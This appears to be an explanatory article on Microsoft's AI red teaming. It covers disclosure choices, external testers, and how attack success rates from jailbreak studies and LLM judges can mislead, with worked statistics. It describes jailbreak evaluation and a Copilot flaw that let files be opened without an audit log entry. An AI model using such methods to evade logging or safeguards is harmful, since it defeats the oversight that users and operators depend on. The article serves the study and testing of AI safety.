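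Outsiders can at least report faults. Microsoft says its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, external researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the logging. For its Zero Day Quest research challenge, Microsoft (2025) offered training sessions from the AI Red Team and an extra 50% on rewards for the most serious flaws. These schemes are a real check on the products but only an indirect check on the red team, because the researchers never learn what it had already found.

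### Microsoft's case for keeping things back

Microsoft's main argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of an attack helps the next attacker. Microsoft promises in its framework to publish a model's risk classification and information about its evaluations, while taking care with details that could create safety risks or are commercially sensitive. Feffer and colleagues accept the security argument and add that a complete record of a red teaming exercise might overwhelm readers.

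The security argument justifies only some of these omissions. A working attack on a live product should stay private until the developers have fixed it. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of hours spent on red teaming, the number of serious findings still open at launch, or the number of failures among 2,000 images. Commercial sensitivity might explain some of these gaps, but that reason serves the company more than its customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given omission is for security or commercial reasons.

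Microsoft has also released open testing tools. Anyone can download PyRIT, which automates attacks, and ASSERT, released in 2026, turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. An outside group can use these tools to attack a released product and publish the results, but to repeat Microsoft's own tests it would also need the same prompts, scoring rules and version of the product. Even if the product has a low failure rate today, the rate may have been higher at launch.

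### Letting other people in

The External Red Team Alliance is Microsoft's most direct response to the complaint that it evaluates its own work. The university laboratories that receive the alliance's gifts and the specialists in its network are independent in very different ways.

*Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories got that much, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards product requirements or set deliverables. That leaves the researchers free to pursue their own questions, but it also means that they don't have to test any Microsoft product and that Microsoft doesn't have to show them one before release.

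The specialists in the network could see much more, so the terms of their participation matter more. Microsoft is building the network, and NYU describes the Alliance as led by the AI Red Team, so that team appears to have a large say in who examines it. In its announcement of the Alliance, Microsoft gives no selection criteria and doesn't say whether the specialists will have access to unreleased models or earlier findings, or whether they may publish what they discover. If they need Microsoft's permission to publish, they would improve the testing but not make it much easier for the public to check.

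A similar question applies to the outside evaluators that Microsoft already uses. Under its framework, internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in a third party. Microsoft says that some of these outsiders get direct access to the model, while others only review tests that the company has run, which lets them look for errors but not repeat the tests themselves. Microsoft promises to disclose, "where applicable", how far third parties were involved.

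Independent evaluators, including the unnamed assessor of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, tested Microsoft's own models in 2026. The role of governments is less clear. In May, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) set out partnerships with the US centre and the UK AI Security Institute. The work with the US centre includes developing shared datasets and more reproducible ways of testing AI systems under attack. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report says the two agreements allow evaluators with national security expertise to help examine its models, including attempts to get round their safeguards. The report also counts government research institutes among the eight specialist partners that helped assess Microsoft's technologies over the previous year, but its main text does not say which institute tested which model or what it found.

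## Can red teaming measure how safe a product is?

Even if Microsoft published everything its red team found, a customer would not know how often a product fails, because a red teamer tries to make a system fail at least once. To estimate how often it fails, someone has to decide which conversations to include, take a representative sample of them and judge every reply by the same rule.

*Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft's guide for customers that build products on language models, says that red teaming is "not a replacement for systematic measurement". Microsoft also asks whoever reports the results to make sure that readers don't take specific examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. It recommends starting with a round of manual red teaming to list the harms, and then measuring them.

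Ten screenshots of a chatbot encouraging self-harm could come from ten attempts or from ten thousand. Microsoft suggests that testers log each example they find, with the date, the prompt and the output. Such a log may leave out failed attempts, which are needed to calculate how often the chatbot produces harmful output. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training page for developers, advises them to document the red team's successes to help determine the "realistic likelihood" of harmful output, but successes alone can't establish that likelihood.

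Microsoft distinguished red teaming from measurement before Feffer and colleagues published their critique in January 2024. It had released a version of the guide by August 2023, when Microsoft mentioned it on its security blog. The current text refers to Microsoft Foundry, a product name from 2025, so the company has since revised the guide and may have changed the wording. But other documents from 2023 make the same distinction. In *Deploy large language models responsibly with Azure AI*, a Microsoft employee posting as slbird (2023) called red teaming useful for finding gaps but said developers also need evaluations to tell how well their mitigations work. In October 2023, in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that systematic measurement was important for understanding how prevalent risks are.

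Tori Westerhoff, who leads the AI Red Team's operations, made the same distinction on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, calling the team an "indicator light" and "not the full workup".

Bullwinkel and colleagues make the related but different point that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark does produce a rate, but only for known harms. They see the methods as complementary, since a red team can discover a new kind of harm and researchers can then build a benchmark for it.

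Microsoft did something similar with Bing Chat. In its account for the Frontier Model Forum, the company says it used examples from the weekly red teaming sprints as seeds for larger measurement datasets. A dataset built from successful attacks is useful for checking whether a fix has worked, but it overrepresents the requests most likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on it will probably be higher than the rate ordinary users encounter.

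### What one harmful reply leaves unknown

Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that even after a tester finds a prompt that gets a harmful reply, the team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to get a harmful reply again. The team also has little insight into why the model replied as it did, so it has little idea which other prompts might have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful, so the team needs a detailed policy for judging it.

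More testing removes only some of this uncertainty. A tester who sends the same prompt several hundred times will get a good estimate of how often it causes harm, but the repetition won't show why. A developer who doesn't know the cause may block that prompt and leave similar ones unblocked. Repetition also can't settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

Testing on this scale also usually requires an automated judge, which, as the team found, is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

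### Fifty pictures of a boss

One case study by Bullwinkel and colleagues came quite close to a measurement. Testers wanted to know whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes, so they wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. This was more like an experiment than an attack, because the prompts, the number of tries and the thing to count were all fixed. But the paper shows four sample images and doesn't report the counts.

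Suppose 40 of the 50 images had shown a male boss. The observed rate would be 80%, but another 50 images from the same prompt would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, runs from about 67% to 89%. That would be good evidence that the generator draws male bosses more often than female ones, but a sample this small would be much less useful for judging whether a fix worked. If the developers changed the model and 35 of the next 50 images showed male bosses, the drop could easily be chance. With 500 images and the same 80% rate, the interval would narrow to between about 76% and 83%.

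The interval would also apply only to that prompt and that configuration of the generator. A customer couldn't use it to predict how the generator draws nurses or pilots, or what it will do after an update. People would also draw different conclusions from the same 50 pictures about how biased the generator is, because some would compare the 80% with an even split and others with the actual share of men among managers.

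### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Researchers and companies now often summarize red teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attack goals that a judge scores as achieved. They use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a mitigation has worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. All six authors work at Microsoft, four of them at Microsoft Research.

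Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survived, against 40% on the old one, a doctor would want to know that the patients were typical and that the researchers had followed both groups for the same time before calling the new treatment better. It would be unfair to compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but they found comparisons much like this in well-known studies of jailbreaks.

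They set out two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to.

To meet these conditions, they recommend that testers write a "probabilistic threat model" before testing. It defines what counts as a successful attack, the mix of harmful requests to test, and the test conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. The threat model used by Bullwinkel and colleagues doesn't include how common each kind of request is. Without that, testers can describe failures very well but can't say what the overall failure rate represents.

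#### Counting different things

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. For the rival method, Huang's group scored one response per harmful request. For their own, they generated 392 responses per request and scored the one that a program picked as most promising.

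The chance of finding at least one failure depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it gets through all 392 without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 392, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 98%. The same system would have an attack success rate of 1% if the rate is the share of tries that succeed, and about 98% if it is the chance that any of the 392 succeeds.

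Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. The success rate on a single try stayed at around 20% under most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose substantially as the settings made the model's output more varied.

Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to each of two chatbots, and each chatbot fails on 20% of single tries. The first always fails on the same 20 requests and never on the other 80, while the second has a 20% chance of failing each time it gets any of the requests. After 49 tries at every request, the first chatbot has still failed on only 20 of them, but the second has failed on practically all 100. The average risk from someone who asks once is the same for both, but an attacker who keeps trying would get far more out of the second. Single-try and repeated-try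 failure rates are both legitimate measures, but they measure different risks, so a company that reports an attack success rate of 5% tells its customers little unless it also gives the number of tries.

Repetition can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without using a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge scored at least one response as a success. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, and the best scored 88%. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the requests may have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

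#### Bad questions and bad judges

Two rates can count the same thing and still be poor measurements. Chu and colleagues wrote those 160 requests to break AI companies' usage policies, but some were not obviously harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100%, even though it might have violated the policy only once.

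The judge can distort the rate too. Let *t* be the true share of responses that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average:

reported rate = (*h* × *t*) + (*f* × (1 − *t*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet one system gets a reported rate of 46% and the other 60%. Their figures imply these counts for every 100 responses:

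| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. With System A, it mostly misses real failures, and with System B, it mostly raises false alarms. A customer who saw only the reported rates would choose System A, even though both systems have a true failure rate of 50%. Anyone who knew *h* and *f* for each system could calculate the true rate from the reported one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's performance separately for every system, since one overall accuracy figure wouldn't show this difference in its mistakes.

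Real judges can disagree by even more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge found an attack success rate of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT found 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which made Haiku look more dangerous than Sonnet instead of safer. Unless the judges used different standards of harm, at least one was badly wrong about Haiku.

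False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, as one hopes they are in a finished product. If 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, the reported rate will be about 6%, and most of the flagged responses will be harmless.

All these calculations depend on each response having a correct verdict. For what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as stereotyping, testers have to agree on how to define the risk before anyone can measure how accurate a judge is.

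Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that is meant only to find examples. They say it can provide an "existence proof" that a failure is possible and uncover dangers nobody had thought of. Most of the case studies in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper are of this kind. The objections apply once someone turns the results into a rate and compares it with another rate.

### The score Microsoft gives its customers

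The AI Red Teaming Agent, a PyRIT-based tool that Microsoft (2025) launched for its customers as a public preview, reports an attack success rate. It also gives the customer a scorecard that covers attack techniques and risk categories. A specially trained language model helps generate the attacks, and Microsoft's automated evaluators score each attack and response. In a November update, Microsoft (2025) extended the tool, still in preview, to AI agents and said it had more than 20 attack strategies.

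In its instructions for running the tool, Microsoft warns that some features of the preview might not be supported or might have "constrained capabilities". This general warning about unfinished software doesn't help a customer decide whether a score of 2% is really better than one of 4%.

In a post on Microsoft's developer blog, an employee used the Agent to compare three versions of an application that answers questions from retrieved documents. The attack success rate was 0% with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 2% with Meta's llama3.1:8b, and 12.5% with a smaller model, hermes3:3b. The gpt-4o-mini version ran on Microsoft's own service, where a content filter blocked many of the attacks, while the other two ran on Ollama, software for running models on one's own computer. The employee explained this difference and expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0% even without the filter.

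This is a reasonable comparison of three complete set-ups, since a customer who uses Microsoft's service also gets the filter, but it lacks conceptual coherence as a comparison of three models because one of them had extra protection. The small differences may also be due to chance. In a test of 50 attempts, 2% would be a single success, and a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Microsoft charges customers for the evaluations they use, so a larger and more informative test costs more.

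The Agent is better suited to comparing an application with an earlier version of itself. Microsoft promotes it partly for this, saying its reports "visualize and track safety improvements". If the customer keeps the attacks, the number of tries and the evaluator the same, the two rates should at least count the same thing. The evaluator could still make different mistakes before and after the change. For example, a new metaprompt might make the application refuse in an unusual way that the evaluator labels as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues mention such a case, in which judges often scored a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

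A customer following the researchers' advice would have people label a sample of responses from each version, including some that the evaluator had passed, and use the labels to correct the two rates. This manual work makes an automated tool less convenient. A customer who only wants to find faults can skip the corrections and read the successful attacks.
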